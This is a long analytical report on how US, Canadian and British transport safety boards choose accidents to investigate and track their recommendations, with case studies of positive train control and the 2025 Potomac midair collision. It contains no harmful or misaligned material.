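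The Secretary must still report to Congress each year on recommendations about airline operations that the department has refused or not finished. The board must review all its open recommendations at least every five years. It must also explain to Congress each year why it closed any recommendations to the department or the Coast Guard as unacceptable. The new Department of Transportation order requires an annual status update on every open recommendation, which is broader than the old duty. But these updates go to the department's policy office, and the order does not require anyone to publish them.

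It is hard to know how much was lost when the list ended. The board credits its work during the list's lifetime with several major changes, including booster-seat laws, safer aircraft fuel tanks and automatic train control, which took fifty years. But it chose these issues because they mattered and seemed achievable, so some might have succeeded without the list. When the board listed an issue, it also did not always make new requests that someone could be held to. Loss of control in small aircraft was on the list for several years from 2015, but none of the 187 aviation recommendations that Roggow studied named the problem, though the letters about two of them did.

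### Whether adopted changes work

The board closes a recommendation as acceptable when it is satisfied with what the recipient did, whether or not the change has prevented an accident. The NTSB states on an archived page that it "does not conduct formal studies" of its recommendations' costs and benefits. The acceptance rate gives the same weight to a notice sent to aircraft owners as to a national regulation.

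In September 2022 a DHC-3 Otter seaplane crashed near Mutiny Bay, Washington, killing all ten people on board. A lock ring was missing from the mechanism that adjusts the horizontal tail, so part of the mechanism unscrewed in flight. In April 2026 the board closed three resulting recommendations after the manufacturer, De Havilland Canada, acted on them. The company rewrote its maintenance manual to require a new ring whenever mechanics repair or dismantle the part, and it warned operators about unapproved seals that made correct assembly harder. These sensible precautions protect passengers only if mechanics follow the new instructions and owners remove the seals. The board does not mention any check on either in its account of the closures.

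The board does examine the evidence that recipients send. In 2012 it asked the Coast Guard to make its post-accident testing of civilian staff match federal rules for serious marine accidents. The Coast Guard eventually replied that its new policies did this. The board read the policies and found that they did not require alcohol tests for civilian employees, so it closed the recommendation and classed the Coast Guard's action as unacceptable. However, the board checked only documents in this case, and the definition of "Acceptable Action" requires only that the recipient's response "indicates" that the work is complete.

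A change that works at first can still lapse after the board closes the recommendation. According to its *Recommendation Statuses*, the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates industrial chemical accidents, partly addresses this by periodically surveying major closed recommendations to find out whether recipients are still complying.

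## Positive train control: a recommendation that took fifty years

In 1970 the NTSB asked the US rail regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), to look into automatic train control. Railroads finished installing it in December 2020. For most of that time the FRA objected that the system would cost far more than it saved, and later figures largely support that view.

### How the system works

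Positive train control stops a train when its driver fails to. A computer in the locomotive tracks the train's position using satellites or transponders in the track, and receives signals, speed limits and switch positions from trackside units and the control office. If the train is about to pass a red signal, most versions warn the driver and then apply the brakes. According to GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2013), the law requires the system to prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, trains entering work zones, and trains running through a switch left in the wrong position.

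Positive train control does not protect people at grade crossings or trespassers on the tracks, who together account for 95% of rail-related deaths. Other train accidents killed about ten people a year from 2003 to 2012.

The NTSB (2021) counts 154 accidents that positive train control could have prevented, the first at Darien, Connecticut, in 1969 and the last at Carey, Ohio, in 2019. The board estimated that such accidents killed 303 people and injured 6,800 over those 50 years (CNN, 2019), or about six deaths a year. In *PTC's 50th Anniversary?*, David Schanoes, a retired railway manager, objects to such counts. He points out that civilians could not readily use satellite positioning until the 1990s, so a system that relied on it could not have prevented the earlier accidents. But since the 1920s, some American railroads had used simpler equipment that could stop a train automatically.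 The count is a better measure of how often this kind of accident happened than of how many lives the modern system would have saved.

### From a study to a rule

In August 1969 two commuter trains collided head-on near Darien on a single-track line, killing four people. One driver had a written order to pull into a siding and let the other train pass. The NTSB's *Penn Central Company Collision of Trains N-48 and N-49 at Darien, Connecticut* (1970) could not establish why he kept going, but concluded that he had probably misunderstood a hand signal and not read the order. The line had no automatic control to stop his train. The board recommended that the FRA, if Congress gave it new powers, "study the feasibility" of requiring automatic control where passenger trains had to meet other trains.

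The FRA supported a research programme and replied in 1972 that the cost and the amount of equipment made such a system impossible for the time being. The board closed the recommendation as acceptable. In *Congratulations, NTSB!*, Schanoes uses this exchange to mock the board's claim to have sought positive train control for fifty years. The first request was indeed much narrower. The board had asked only for a study, so it could accept the FRA's answer even though no train got the equipment.

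In 1971 the NTSB told the FRA that the agency now had the necessary powers and should require automatic speed control on all passenger trains. In 1973 the NTSB asked for automatic control, or special procedures to prevent collisions, on high-speed commuter trains. Of the 205 railroad recommendations the board had sent the FRA since 1968, it still considered 90 open in July 1978, according to GAO. GAO recommended that the Department of Transportation change its criteria so that the department and the board would agree on which recommendations were open.

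The request took roughly its modern form in 1987, after four collisions killed 19 people and injured 356. In its *Safety Recommendation*, a letter to the head of the FRA, the NTSB complained of more than ten years of "unfulfilled expectations" and asked the FRA to require a system on main lines that would keep all trains apart. The board also closed an earlier recommendation as unacceptable and superseded, a grade that today's acceptance rate excludes. In 1990 it put the issue on its first Most Wanted List.

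### The objection in numbers

Congress asked for three reports on positive train control. The reports, from 1994, 1999 and 2004, all found that the safety benefits alone could not justify the cost, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control Systems* (2010). The 1994 report estimated the safety savings at $34.5 million a year.

The NTSB replied that year that this figure seemed "vastly understated", because claims after a single serious passenger accident could exceed it. The board also thought the FRA should count commercial benefits, writing that these systems would "never be economically justified" if safety was the only benefit counted.

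In a 2005 study that the FRA funded, Resor, Smith and Patel estimated that the commercial benefits would be very large. The table compares their figures with one the FRA was using at the time of the 2008 Chatsworth collision (Los Angeles Times, *Technology exists to keep trains apart*), the FRA's later analysis, and the railroads' spending as reported by Fortune (2023). The percentages are discount rates, which reduce the value of future costs and benefits.

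| Source of figures | Cost | Benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Resor and colleagues, 2005 | $2.3–4.4 billion over five years, for 99,000 route miles | $2.2–3.8 billion a year, once complete |
| FRA estimate in the Los Angeles Times, 2008 | More than $2.3 billion for 100,000 miles | Not given |
| FRA analysis in GAO, at 3% | $13.2 billion over 20 years | $674 million in safety benefits over 20 years |
| FRA analysis in GAO, at 7% | $9.55 billion over 20 years | $440 million in safety benefits over 20 years |
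| Spending reported by Fortune | Roughly $15 billion over 12 years, for about 58,000 miles | Not given |

By the FRA's later figures, the system would cost about $20 for every $1 of safety benefit. GAO found that some of the data were up to ten years old, and it was not confident in the exact amounts, but it agreed that the costs probably outweighed the benefits. Even safety benefits ten times as large as the FRA's figure would have covered only about half the cost.

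The board's argument about commercial benefits has not held up well either. Most railroads laid the new equipment over their existing signals, and GAO did not expect this type of system to produce commercial benefits by itself. One freight railroad thought linking it to fuel-saving software might cut fuel use by a further 1–2%. The railroads also spent about $260,000 a mile on installation, at least five times what Resor and colleagues had estimated in 2005, though the comparison is rough because the networks and years differ.

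None of this proves the board was wrong to recommend the system, because its recommendations did not have to pass the regulator's cost-benefit test. Only Congress could settle the disagreement unless the estimates changed greatly.

### Chatsworth and the law

By September 2008 positive train control covered only about 4,000 miles of track. Metrolink, the commuter railroad around Los Angeles, had already had one collision that the system could have prevented. In 2002 a freight train ran past a stop signal and hit a Metrolink train in Placentia. NTSB's *Collision of Burlington Northern Santa Fe Freight Train with Metrolink Passenger Train* listed the lack of positive train control as a contributing factor, and the board repeated an earlier recommendation to the FRA.

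On 12 September 2008 another Metrolink train passed a red signal at Chatsworth and collided head-on with a freight train. Twenty-five people died and more than 100 were injured. The NTSB (2010) found that text messages had distracted the driver and that positive train control would have stopped the train before the signal.

The Rail Safety Improvement Act became law 34 days after the collision. It gave railroads until the end of 2015 to install the system on lines carrying passengers and on major freight lines carrying chemicals that are toxic to inhale. But the Federal Railroad Administration notes that a bill requiring positive train control was introduced in the House in May 2007, and that both houses had already passed versions of it before Chatsworth. Senators also had in mind a 2005 collision in Graniteville, South Carolina, where leaking chlorine killed nine people. Chatsworth probably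 hastened the final votes and made the bill harder to oppose.

Congress did not answer the cost objection. Ellig, an economist at the Mercatus Center, found no cost-benefit analysis in the hearings or committee reports on the act. According to the FRA, lawmakers decided that safety justified the system "despite the implementation costs".

Chatsworth also ended a dispute over train crews' use of mobile phones, in which cost mattered much less. After a 2002 collision in Texas, the NTSB had asked the FRA to control phone use, and the FRA replied that the railroads' own rules were enough. The board says it first graded this response acceptable, after the FRA agreed to refer the issue to an advisory committee, and changed the grade to unacceptable in March 2007. The FRA restricted phone use by emergency order 25 days after Chatsworth. The order required no new law or expensive equipment, which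 suggests that a mass-casualty accident can prompt a regulator to act even when money is not the main obstacle.

### A deadline and public figures

The 2015 deadline proved unrealistic for most railroads. The system had more than 20 major components, many of which nobody had developed when the law passed. GAO reported that by the end of 2012, railroads had spent $2.8 billion but fully equipped less than 1% of the locomotives that needed the work.

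Commuter railroads also struggled to get radio frequencies, especially in big cities. Freight railroads had secured most of the spectrum they needed, but the Federal Communications Commission told commuter lines to obtain theirs from existing licence holders. The commission then asked railroads to stop building some antenna towers while it worked out how to handle environmental and tribal reviews. The FRA had ten specialists and a supervisor to review the safety plans of 37 railroads.

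Some of these problems might have been smaller if railroads had started earlier. Burlington Northern ran a trial system on 250 miles of track from 1987 to 1993, but GAO says cost and immature technology prevented a wider rollout. Burlington Northern's successor, BNSF, resumed work on such a system in 2003, and in 2013 it was the only one of the four largest freight railroads that expected to meet the deadline. Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, had installed a system between New Haven and Boston by 2002, after the FRA ordered one for high-speed trains.

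Congress gave railroads three more years after the industry warned that most would miss the deadline, according to Progressive Railroading. In December 2017 an Amtrak train crashed on a new route south of Seattle, killing three people. KSL's *Toll of railroads' speed control lag* reports that the route had opened without positive train control. Many railroads later got until the end of 2020. "There should be no more extensions," board member Jennifer Homendy told CNN in February 2019.

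The 2015 extension law also required each railroad to report its progress to the FRA every year, and the FRA to publish the reports, so outsiders could see which railroads were behind and what they still had to do. According to Schanoes, the FRA put activation of the system at about 98.8% of the requirement in August 2020, but only 65.5% of the arrangements for one railroad's trains to use the system on another's tracks were working. A single grade for the whole industry would not have shown that difference.

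The effect of these reports is hard to separate from that of the deadline, since the law required railroads both to do the work and to report on it. The industry finished five years late, but coverage grew from only about 4,000 miles when the law passed, 38 years after the first recommendation, to about 58,000 miles twelve years later.

Schanoes notes that in some situations the finished system only slows trains to about 20 miles per hour before they collide. By November 2023, the board was asking for improvements, according to Fortune.

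### What the board's register achieved

The board had accepted the FRA's answer to its first request and in 2008 still graded the FRA fairly favourably, so its records did not show decades of plain refusal. Its 2001 recommendation had asked the FRA to require positive train control on main lines, starting with high-risk passenger routes. The FRA had instead paid for trials and written a rule in 2005 that made voluntary installation easier. NTSB staff proposed keeping the grade "Acceptable response – progressing slowly" in their 2008 slides, *Implement Positive Train Control Systems*. NTSB's *Railroad Issue Areas* web page still showed that grade four days after Chatsworth.

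The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) later wrote that before the Graniteville and Chatsworth accidents, the agency, the railroads and the board had generally considered slow installation acceptable because of the cost. The board's grade supports this account, though the FRA had an interest in sharing the responsibility. The grade reflected the FRA's efforts to encourage the technology and gave little sign that about 96% of the network still lacked it. If the board had published the number of miles equipped beside each grade, the lack of progress would have been much harder to miss.

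The board's persistence probably helped in other ways. According to the FRA, Congress became more interested as the board kept investigating accidents that train control might have prevented, and this led to the three reports on costs and benefits. Board staff also advised the working group that defined the system's core functions in 1999. Those functions covered three of the four kinds of accident named in the 2008 law, so Congress did not have to work out from scratch what railroads should install. Nobody can say how much later the law would have come without this work.

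In January 2021 the NTSB announced that it would close three recommendations on positive train control because the response to them was acceptable. One was issued to the freight railroad CSX after a 1996 collision near Silver Spring, Maryland, that killed 11 people.

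## The 2025 Washington midair collision: recorded near misses and fifty recommendations

On the evening of 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on board died. Government databases already held thousands of records of airliners and helicopters passing close to each other near the airport, and controllers there had asked for changes since 2013.

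The jet, American Airlines flight 5342 from Wichita, was about to land on runway 33, whose approach crosses the river. The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted helicopter route along the east bank with a maximum altitude of 200 feet (61 metres). According to NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a helicopter at that height over the shoreline would pass about 75 feet (23 metres) below a jet descending normally to the runway.

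The controller had approved "visual separation", in which one crew takes responsibility for seeing and avoiding the other aircraft. The helicopter's instructor twice reported having the jet in sight, but was probably looking at the wrong lights. The helicopter was also above the route's altitude limit, probably because its altimeter read about 100 feet too low. The board listed the FAA's failures first in its statement of probable cause. The agency had placed the helicopter route too close to the runway approach, had not regularly reviewed the route or the available data, and had not acted on recommendations.

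### What the records contained

After the collision, investigators collected the following figures for the area around the airport. ASIAS is a programme through which the FAA, airlines and others pool safety data.

| Records | Period | Encounters between aeroplanes and helicopters | Who could see them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 close calls | Airlines and ASIAS |
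| Controllers' mandatory reports | March 2013 to March 2024 | 90 close calls | FAA and ASIAS |
| NASA's confidential reporting system | 1988 to 2024 | 33 close calls | Anyone |
| Collision warnings in airliners | 2021 to 2024 | 5,328 cautions and 78 instructions to climb, descend or level off | Airlines and ASIAS |
| Radar data | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically | FAA and ASIAS |
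| Army near-miss reports | October 2019 to February 2025 | None | Army |

The count of 15,214 encounters comes from radar alone, so it includes some that were not near misses because the pilots could see each other and kept apart as intended. In 85 of the encounters, about two a month, the aircraft came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. All 85 involved an arriving airliner.

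Other radar data showed that helicopters often flew too high. Of 523 flights along the northern part of Route 4 in the 13 months before the collision, 260 exceeded the altitude limit at some point. Most of the Army pilots the board interviewed believed that staying below the limit would keep them clear of landing jets.

### Who had warned

In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area. Controllers at the airport formed a working group and proposed moving Route 4 east, over a highway and away from the approach to runway 33. One member told investigators that the proposal went to the tower's manager but that they knew of no reply. Another recalled hearing that the route had to stay because of "continuity of government operations or security". The NTSB could not obtain any document recording the request or a reply.

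In 2022 the group proposed marking three "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, including one where the aircraft later collided. It chose them using reports from the FAA's automated risk-detection system, so some people at the airport had seen the pattern. The FAA did not add them, saying its charting rules reserved hotspots for locations on the ground. Unlike the safety board, the controllers had no right to a reply from the FAA.

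### Why the pattern went unexamined

The FAA had most of the data, and its officials acknowledged at the board's hearing that its air traffic organisation had missed the signs. From June 2022 to May 2025, its automated system flagged 874 encounters around the airport. Staff reviewed these mainly to check whether anyone had broken a rule, and classified none as a near midair collision, even though pilots and controllers reported several close calls in the same period. The FAA did not routinely combine its records to look for clusters. In 2022 it introduced a review process that could have done so, but suspended it after three months to revise it.

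The FAA also had no standard measure of when aircraft were "too close", which made it hard to compare airports or track trends. It had to review helicopter charts every year but could not produce records of any review for Washington. The FAA published the Washington chart in 1986 in response to an NTSB recommendation, and the routes had changed little since then. A recommendation can therefore be carried out and still leave a danger if nobody keeps checking the result.

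Other organisations had less information. PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, required its pilots to report instructions from the collision-avoidance system, but the system does not issue them below 900 feet. The airline had no access to the FAA's radar-based measures. The Army did not ask for FAA data. Defence policy required it to monitor flight data from its helicopters, but it had no money for the programme. Its pilots rarely filed safety reports. Helicopter operators often did not know that they had set off a warning in an airliner. One operator changed its procedures when it found out.

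### When a cluster deserves an investigation

Individually, most of these encounters gave little reason to investigate, because nobody was hurt and the pilots may have been using visual separation as the rules allowed. Together they pointed to a fault in the route's design, which an investigator looking at a single flight could easily have missed. A safety board should therefore be able to open one investigation into a group of near misses, even when none of them would qualify alone.

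Counting warnings alone would not have identified this group. Airliners near the airport received 13.9 instructions from their collision-avoidance systems per 10,000 flights, compared with a national average of 21.7, and the airport ranked 114th of the 257 that the FAA tracked. A board that started with the highest rates would have investigated other airports first, partly because the systems give no such instructions at the low altitudes where Route 4 met the approach.

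How close the aircraft came and whether they kept meeting in the same place were more useful signs. Warnings from controllers, who handled this traffic every day, were another reason to investigate. Controllers had filed more than 172,000 mandatory reports related to the area, but only 90 described close calls with helicopters, so searching by location and type of encounter would have been far more practical than reading them all.

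The FAA's later work suggests that it could have found this pattern before the accident with the tools it had, although patterns are easier to see in hindsight. By April 2025 it had used radar data, collision warnings and near-miss reports to examine helicopter routes at other airports, and had identified hazards there. The NTSB could not have done the same on its own, because it can see the FAA's combined proximity data only under an agreement with ASIAS. An investigator needs access to the underlying records to choose cases by cluster.

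### Earlier requests for warning equipment

Since 2020, aircraft in the busiest US airspace have had to broadcast their position through ADS-B Out, with exceptions for sensitive military flights. ADS-B In receives these broadcasts and can show pilots the traffic around them. In 2007, the FAA proposed to require only ADS-B Out. The board objected in February 2008, arguing that ADS-B In would bring an "immediate and substantial contribution to safety", especially near airports.

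Congress told the FAA in 2012 to begin work on a rule requiring ADS-B In at crowded airports, then repealed the instruction in 2018 before the agency had issued one. In 2021, after two sightseeing aircraft collided in Alaska, the board made three narrower recommendations:

- **A-21-15:** require air tour operators in busy tour areas to have traffic warnings that use both ADS-B Out and In.
- **A-21-16:** require other aircraft in those areas to broadcast ADS-B Out.
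- **A-21-17:** require traffic warnings that use both systems on all charter, air taxi and commuter flights.

The FAA replied in 2023 that its existing rules were adequate. It gave the same reply about recommendation A-21-15 on 6 November 2024, twelve weeks before the Washington collision.

The board later listed the FAA's failure to act on earlier recommendations, including those on ADS-B In, as a contributing factor. But none of the three recommendations from 2021 would have required ADS-B In on a scheduled airliner or an Army helicopter. The broader requirement the board supported in 2008 might have helped. In a simulation, a suitable system would have warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision, 40 seconds earlier than the warning they received.

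The helicopter's pilots had tablets that could have warned them 48 seconds before impact. But Army pilots did not usually watch the tablets when flying low, and could not have heard the alerts over the engine noise. In its new recommendation, the board therefore asks for alerts that crews can hear.

### Fifty recommendations

The board issued two urgent recommendations in March 2025. In one, it asked the FAA to close part of Route 4 whenever aircraft were landing on runway 33 or taking off from the same runway in the opposite direction. The FAA had restricted the airspace immediately after the collision, and three days after the board's request it removed that part of the route from its charts. The removal came 44 days after the collision and was a bigger change than the one controllers had first proposed in 2013.

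The final report, adopted on 27 January 2026, added fifty recommendations:

| Recipient | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Aviation Administration | 33 | Require ADS-B In wherever ADS-B Out is compulsory; create a public database of close encounters |
| US Army | 8 | Monitor helicopter flight data; find out why pilots rarely report safety problems |
| Department of War Policy Board on Federal Aviation | 5 | Require ADS-B In on military aircraft in the same airspace |
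| Department of Transportation | 2 | Set up an independent review of safety culture in the FAA's air traffic organisation |
| Department of Transportation's inspector general | 1 | Audit how air traffic facilities manage and share safety data |
| RTCA, an aviation standards body | 1 | Finish the standard for a new helicopter collision-avoidance system |

Two of the recommendations to the FAA directly address the unexamined data. Under A-26-37, the agency would define a close encounter objectively and publish the location of each one. Under A-26-38, it would tell everyone involved in a near miss while the evidence is still available. Neither sets a number of encounters at which someone must investigate, so the database would make clusters easier to find without ensuring that anyone examined them.

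### What the recipients say they have done

In a January 2026 memorandum, the FAA told the board that it had audited helicopter charts nationwide and would finish the necessary updates by 29 October. It planned to publish stricter route-design procedures in December. It had also eliminated Route 4, changed other helicopter routes and zones around Washington, and begun to combine its safety management systems into one.

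The Army ordered checks of its aircraft's transponders in April 2025. It also changed its reporting system so that every report goes to a unit safety officer, who must respond. In October 2026 it published its own investigation. ABC News' *Army finds systemic failures behind DC midair collision* (2026) reports that the investigation identified many systemic breakdowns and recommended numerous steps for the military.

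The FAA's dispute with the board over using past midair collisions to train controllers shows why such accounts need checking. The FAA declined to use the board's examples but reported that, by the end of 2017, all its controllers had completed a course in "threat and error management", a method of spotting and reducing risks. When investigators interviewed controllers at the Washington tower after the 2025 collision, none knew the term or the ideas such a course would normally cover. They may have taken the course and forgotten it, which would mean it had little lasting effect.

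The board's chair gave a much less favourable view of progress in July 2026. She wrote in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* (Homendy, 2026) that "we are no closer today to addressing many of the serious safety gaps" and called for all fifty recommendations to be carried out. The statement put pressure on Congress and the recipients, but it did not list which recommendations had progressed or who was responsible for the delays.

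In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *NTSB*, an article for the aviation news site AVweb, that the board considered 11 of the FAA's 33 responses unacceptable, including its response on ADS-B In. An FAA official had said at the board's 2025 hearing that the agency supported requiring the equipment, but the board said the FAA had still not indicated whether it would pursue a rule. The FAA had finished reviewing helicopter routes in four cities and was working on six more.

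The count of 11 is more informative than a general complaint, but it covers only one recipient, and the other 22 responses could be plans rather than finished work. A more useful public report would list the latest reply, the board's grade and the evidence of completion for each of the fifty recommendations.

### The bill in Congress

The House and Senate had competing bills on the collision and left for their August recess without agreeing on a final version. On 17 November, Senator Ted Cruz announced a deal alongside victims' families, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* (2026). The military provisions took longer, and the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026) announced a final agreement on 7 December between the four committees responsible for aviation and the armed forces.

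*Congress Strikes Deal on ADS-B Legislation* (Daleo, 2026) explains that the bill would require ADS-B In on all aircraft that must broadcast ADS-B Out, including military ones. It would also require reviews of helicopter routes. Daleo reports that the bill would fulfil some of the board's recommendations, so the others would still depend on the agencies. In November, the National Academies, which advise the government on science, called for stronger safety oversight and a full assessment of the airport's capacity, according to *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA* (Ryan, 2026).

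The bill was not yet law on 8 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Congressional Package Would Require ADS-B In by Dec. 31, 2031* (2026). If it passes, aircraft owners will have until the end of 2031 to comply. That deadline is nearly seven years after the collision and almost 24 years after the board objected to the FAA's decision to leave ADS-B In out of its rule.

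## Canada, Britain and Australia: other rules for choosing and following up

Nobody investigated the near misses around Washington as a group. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada (TSB) has a class of investigation for such patterns. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) must by law investigate some near misses, and the rail regulator follows up most of RAIB's recommendations. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) may investigate almost any accident or incident, but must do so only when a minister orders it.

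### Six classes in Canada

Under Canadian law, the TSB investigates "selected" accidents and incidents involving aircraft, ships, trains and pipelines. The board chooses which ones, subject to Canada's international commitments. It received 3,354 reports in 2025, 1,292 of them about accidents, according to *TSB releases 2025 annual transportation occurrence statistics* (2026). Staff sort each report into one of six classes. The descriptions and targets in this table come from the TSB's *Policy on Occurrence Classification* (2018), and the average times come from its *2026-27 Departmental Plan*.

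| Class | What it covers | Target | Average, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A pattern across a series of events | 730 days | 1,528 days |
| 2 | A major event affecting many people, very likely to teach something new | 600 days | 925 days |
| 3 | A serious event, quite likely to teach something new | 450 days | 683 days |
| 4 | An event with some important consequences but a low chance of new lessons | 220 days | 305 days |
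| 5 | An event with little to teach, for which staff only collect data | 60 days | 43 days |
| 6 | A foreign event, in which the TSB may help another country | None | Not given |

Only 13% of investigations in classes 1 to 4 finished on time in 2024–25, down from 32% two years earlier. The goal is 60%.

Even a fatal accident can fall into class 5. The directors of investigations choose the class, and must consider how likely the case is to yield new lessons and how likely it is to happen again. They also ask how much other equipment might have the same fault, and whether the public expects an investigation. They must record their reasons, but the policy does not require them to publish them. They must also brief the board's members before moving a case from class 2, 3 or 4 down to class 5.

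The TSB can send investigators to the scene before it classifies an accident. In January 2026 a passenger train hit two trucks parked close to the track in Saint-Alexandre-de-Kamouraska, Quebec. The TSB's chair, Yoan Marier, told a parliamentary committee that the board sent a team and then took a few weeks to classify the accident (*Evidence of meeting #28 for Government Operations and Estimates*, openparliament.ca). Visiting first lets investigators secure evidence that would soon disappear, and the board can decide later whether to commit to a long inquiry.

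The class also limits what an investigation can produce. A class 4 report may carry a safety message, but it contains no findings or recommendations. So a director who puts a case in class 4 rules out a recommendation unless new information justifies moving the case up.

Class 1 is the class of investigation that would have suited the Washington case. Investigators can start from risks found in earlier cases or from a pattern in the statistics, even if no single event was serious. But the TSB seldom uses it. The board had no completion time to report for either of the two years before 2024–25, and the average for 2024–25 was more than four years. Investigators may issue interim reports, which matters a great deal if aircraft are still flying the same route.

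Under TSB policy, investigators should also investigate a new event if it probably involves a risk they have already found, to strengthen the case for action. By contrast, the NTSB's rail office told auditors in 2006 that it gave priority to new issues.

### The Watchlist and Lac-Mégantic

Since 2010 the TSB has published a Watchlist of the most serious unresolved problems in Canadian transport. The October 2025 edition, announced in *TSB WATCHLIST* (2025), lists seven problems, plus drug and alcohol use as an emerging issue. One is runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway without permission. These rose from 539 in 2018 to 639 in 2024. Directors must take the Watchlist into account when they classify an event, so a problem that recipients have not fixed is more likely to attract another investigation.

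In July 2013 an unattended oil train rolled down a slope into the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic, derailed and caught fire, killing 47 people. Uncontrolled train movements were on the TSB's Watchlist until October 2025. The TSB removed them because their number had fallen, though its announcement does not give the size of the fall, and because it had closed two related recommendations as fully satisfactory. It had issued those recommendations in 2020 and 2022, so it still considered the existing protection inadequate years after the disaster.

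Missed signals remain on the list, and the TSB counted 303 of them between 2019 and mid-2025. In 2022 it asked Transport Canada, the federal department that regulates the railways, to introduce automatic train control faster on high-speed corridors and key routes. The department has still not provided a detailed plan or clear timetable. Marier told the trade magazine The Safety Mag, in *Transportation Safety Board flags 78 outstanding recommendations*, that the department seemed to have moved away from its own 2030 deadline.

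### How Canada grades replies

Federal ministers must reply to a recommendation within 90 days. Other recipients do not have to reply, though the TSB's *Recommendations* page notes that they usually do. The board then grades the reply using the TSB's *Assessment rating guide*:

- **Fully Satisfactory:** the action taken will eliminate the hazard or substantially reduce it.
- **Satisfactory Intent:** the planned action would do the same, and the recipient has made meaningful progress.
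- **Satisfactory in Part:** the action will reduce the hazard, but not substantially.
- **Unsatisfactory:** the recipient has neither taken nor proposed any action that would reduce the hazard.
- **Unable to Assess:** the recipient has not replied, or has given too little detail.
- **Not Yet Assessed:** the recommendation is recent, and the board has not received or graded a reply.

The board may also grade a reply Unsatisfactory if the recommendation is more than five years old and the recipient has no precise plan or timeline. Under the Canadian guide, recipients get no credit for agreeing that a problem exists. The board downgraded Transport Canada's response on train control to Unsatisfactory in July 2026, before the recommendation was five years old. The NTSB had no five-year rule for positive train control, and in 2008 it still graded the US regulator's response as acceptable but slow.

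Only a Fully Satisfactory grade closes a recommendation. If some risk remains but further pressure seems pointless, the board can mark the recommendation "Dormant" and review it occasionally. The grades depend on an action's expected effect as well as its actual effect, and the guide does not require anyone to inspect the change or measure its results.

By July 2026 the board had graded 84% of responses since 1990 as Fully Satisfactory, according to *TSB's annual review* (2026), and 78 recommendations were outstanding. It had assessed 57 responses that year but closed only one recommendation, on keeping pilots proficient at flying by instruments. A year like that hardly changes the overall share, which was 82.9% in 2020 and 84.5% in 2021, according to the board's *Reassessments of outstanding safety recommendations highlight both progress and continued need* (2021). The TSB (2025) also reported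 84% for the previous year.

The TSB also publishes the average age of its active recommendations, which is a better guide to delay. In 2024–25 the average was 9.6 years, against a target of eight. One active recommendation dates from 1995 and would require all ships' officers to train in communication and teamwork on the bridge. Marier told The Safety Mag that amendments to the regulations had "got delayed many, many times", but added that most outstanding recommendations are more recent.

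Marier told the parliamentary committee in February 2026 that the board had issued 630 recommendations and that the 16% not yet fully satisfactory came to 81, but 16% of 630 is about 100. Some of the missing 20 or so may be dormant. If so, a reader who looked only at the outstanding total would overlook hazards that nobody has removed.

Many of the oldest disputes are about risk. The board wants Transport Canada to require stability assessments for all small commercial fishing vessels, which have been an issue in several fatal accidents. In its latest reply, the department said it did not intend to change its regulations. The board graded the reply Unsatisfactory, which is the most it can do.

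### What Britain's rail investigators must examine

The RAIB must investigate a derailment or collision that kills someone, seriously injures at least five people or causes extensive damage. Its *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) explains that the RAIB must also investigate events that could have led to a serious accident "under slightly different circumstances", or that have an obvious bearing on how railways manage or regulate safety. It may investigate any other reportable accident if doing so would improve safety.

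The duty to examine near misses goes further than the rules for American railways, but it still leaves a lot to judgement, because somebody has to decide how different the circumstances would have had to be for an accident to happen. Not every death leads to a full investigation either. After several recent deaths at level crossings, the RAIB wrote a note for the coroner instead.

In 2025 the RAIB received 488 notifications and carried out 54 preliminary examinations. These led to 16 full investigations, eight short reports called safety digests, five industry reviews and seven letters to coroners. It took no further action on another 16. For the remaining two, it wrote to the industry to explain how the event related to earlier accidents and why it would not investigate. It publishes the broad content of such letters, so outsiders can judge at least a few of its refusals. The NTSB publishes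 nothing similar about the road crashes it turns down.

A safety digest identifies lessons but makes no recommendations. The RAIB may publish one when it has already investigated the same problem, or when the main issue is people not following existing rules. Digests save investigators from repeating themselves, but a recurring hazard can get less attention each time as a result.

In April 2022 a train almost overturned at Spital Junction, near Peterborough, because its driver had misread a signal and taken a low-speed turn too fast. The same thing happened there in May 2023. The RAIB fully investigated both events. Similar events followed at Manor Park in 2024 and at Grantham and Cambridge Junction in 2025. The RAIB published digests on three of these events, and after another at Grantham it wrote to the regulator. The regulator replied that it was pressing the industry to control the risk.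 At the end of 2025, four recommendations from the two Spital investigations were still open.

Under the Canadian policy, the later events would have been candidates for further investigation. Investigating them might not have achieved more, since the RAIB had already explained the hazard and told the regulator about it. The RAIB's approach also leaves time for other work. Its full reports took an average of 11.7 months in 2025, although it published only ten.

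### When the regulator keeps track

The RAIB addresses most of its recommendations to the regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR). The ORR passes them to whoever can make the change, often Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's railway infrastructure. Recipients have three months to reply with their plans and timescales, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025). The ORR assesses what they have done, with help from technical experts, and reports back to the RAIB.

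The ORR closes a recommendation when the recipient has considered it and provided evidence either of action or of a good reason for not acting. The key to a RAIB *Recommendation Status Report* on a derailment at Audenshaw shows that "Closed" replaced the earlier grades "implemented", "implemented by alternative means" and "non-implementation". The ORR's *RAIB recommendation status category descriptions* uses the older scale, which has a separate grade for justified refusals. Counting refusals now requires more information than the "Closed" status provides.

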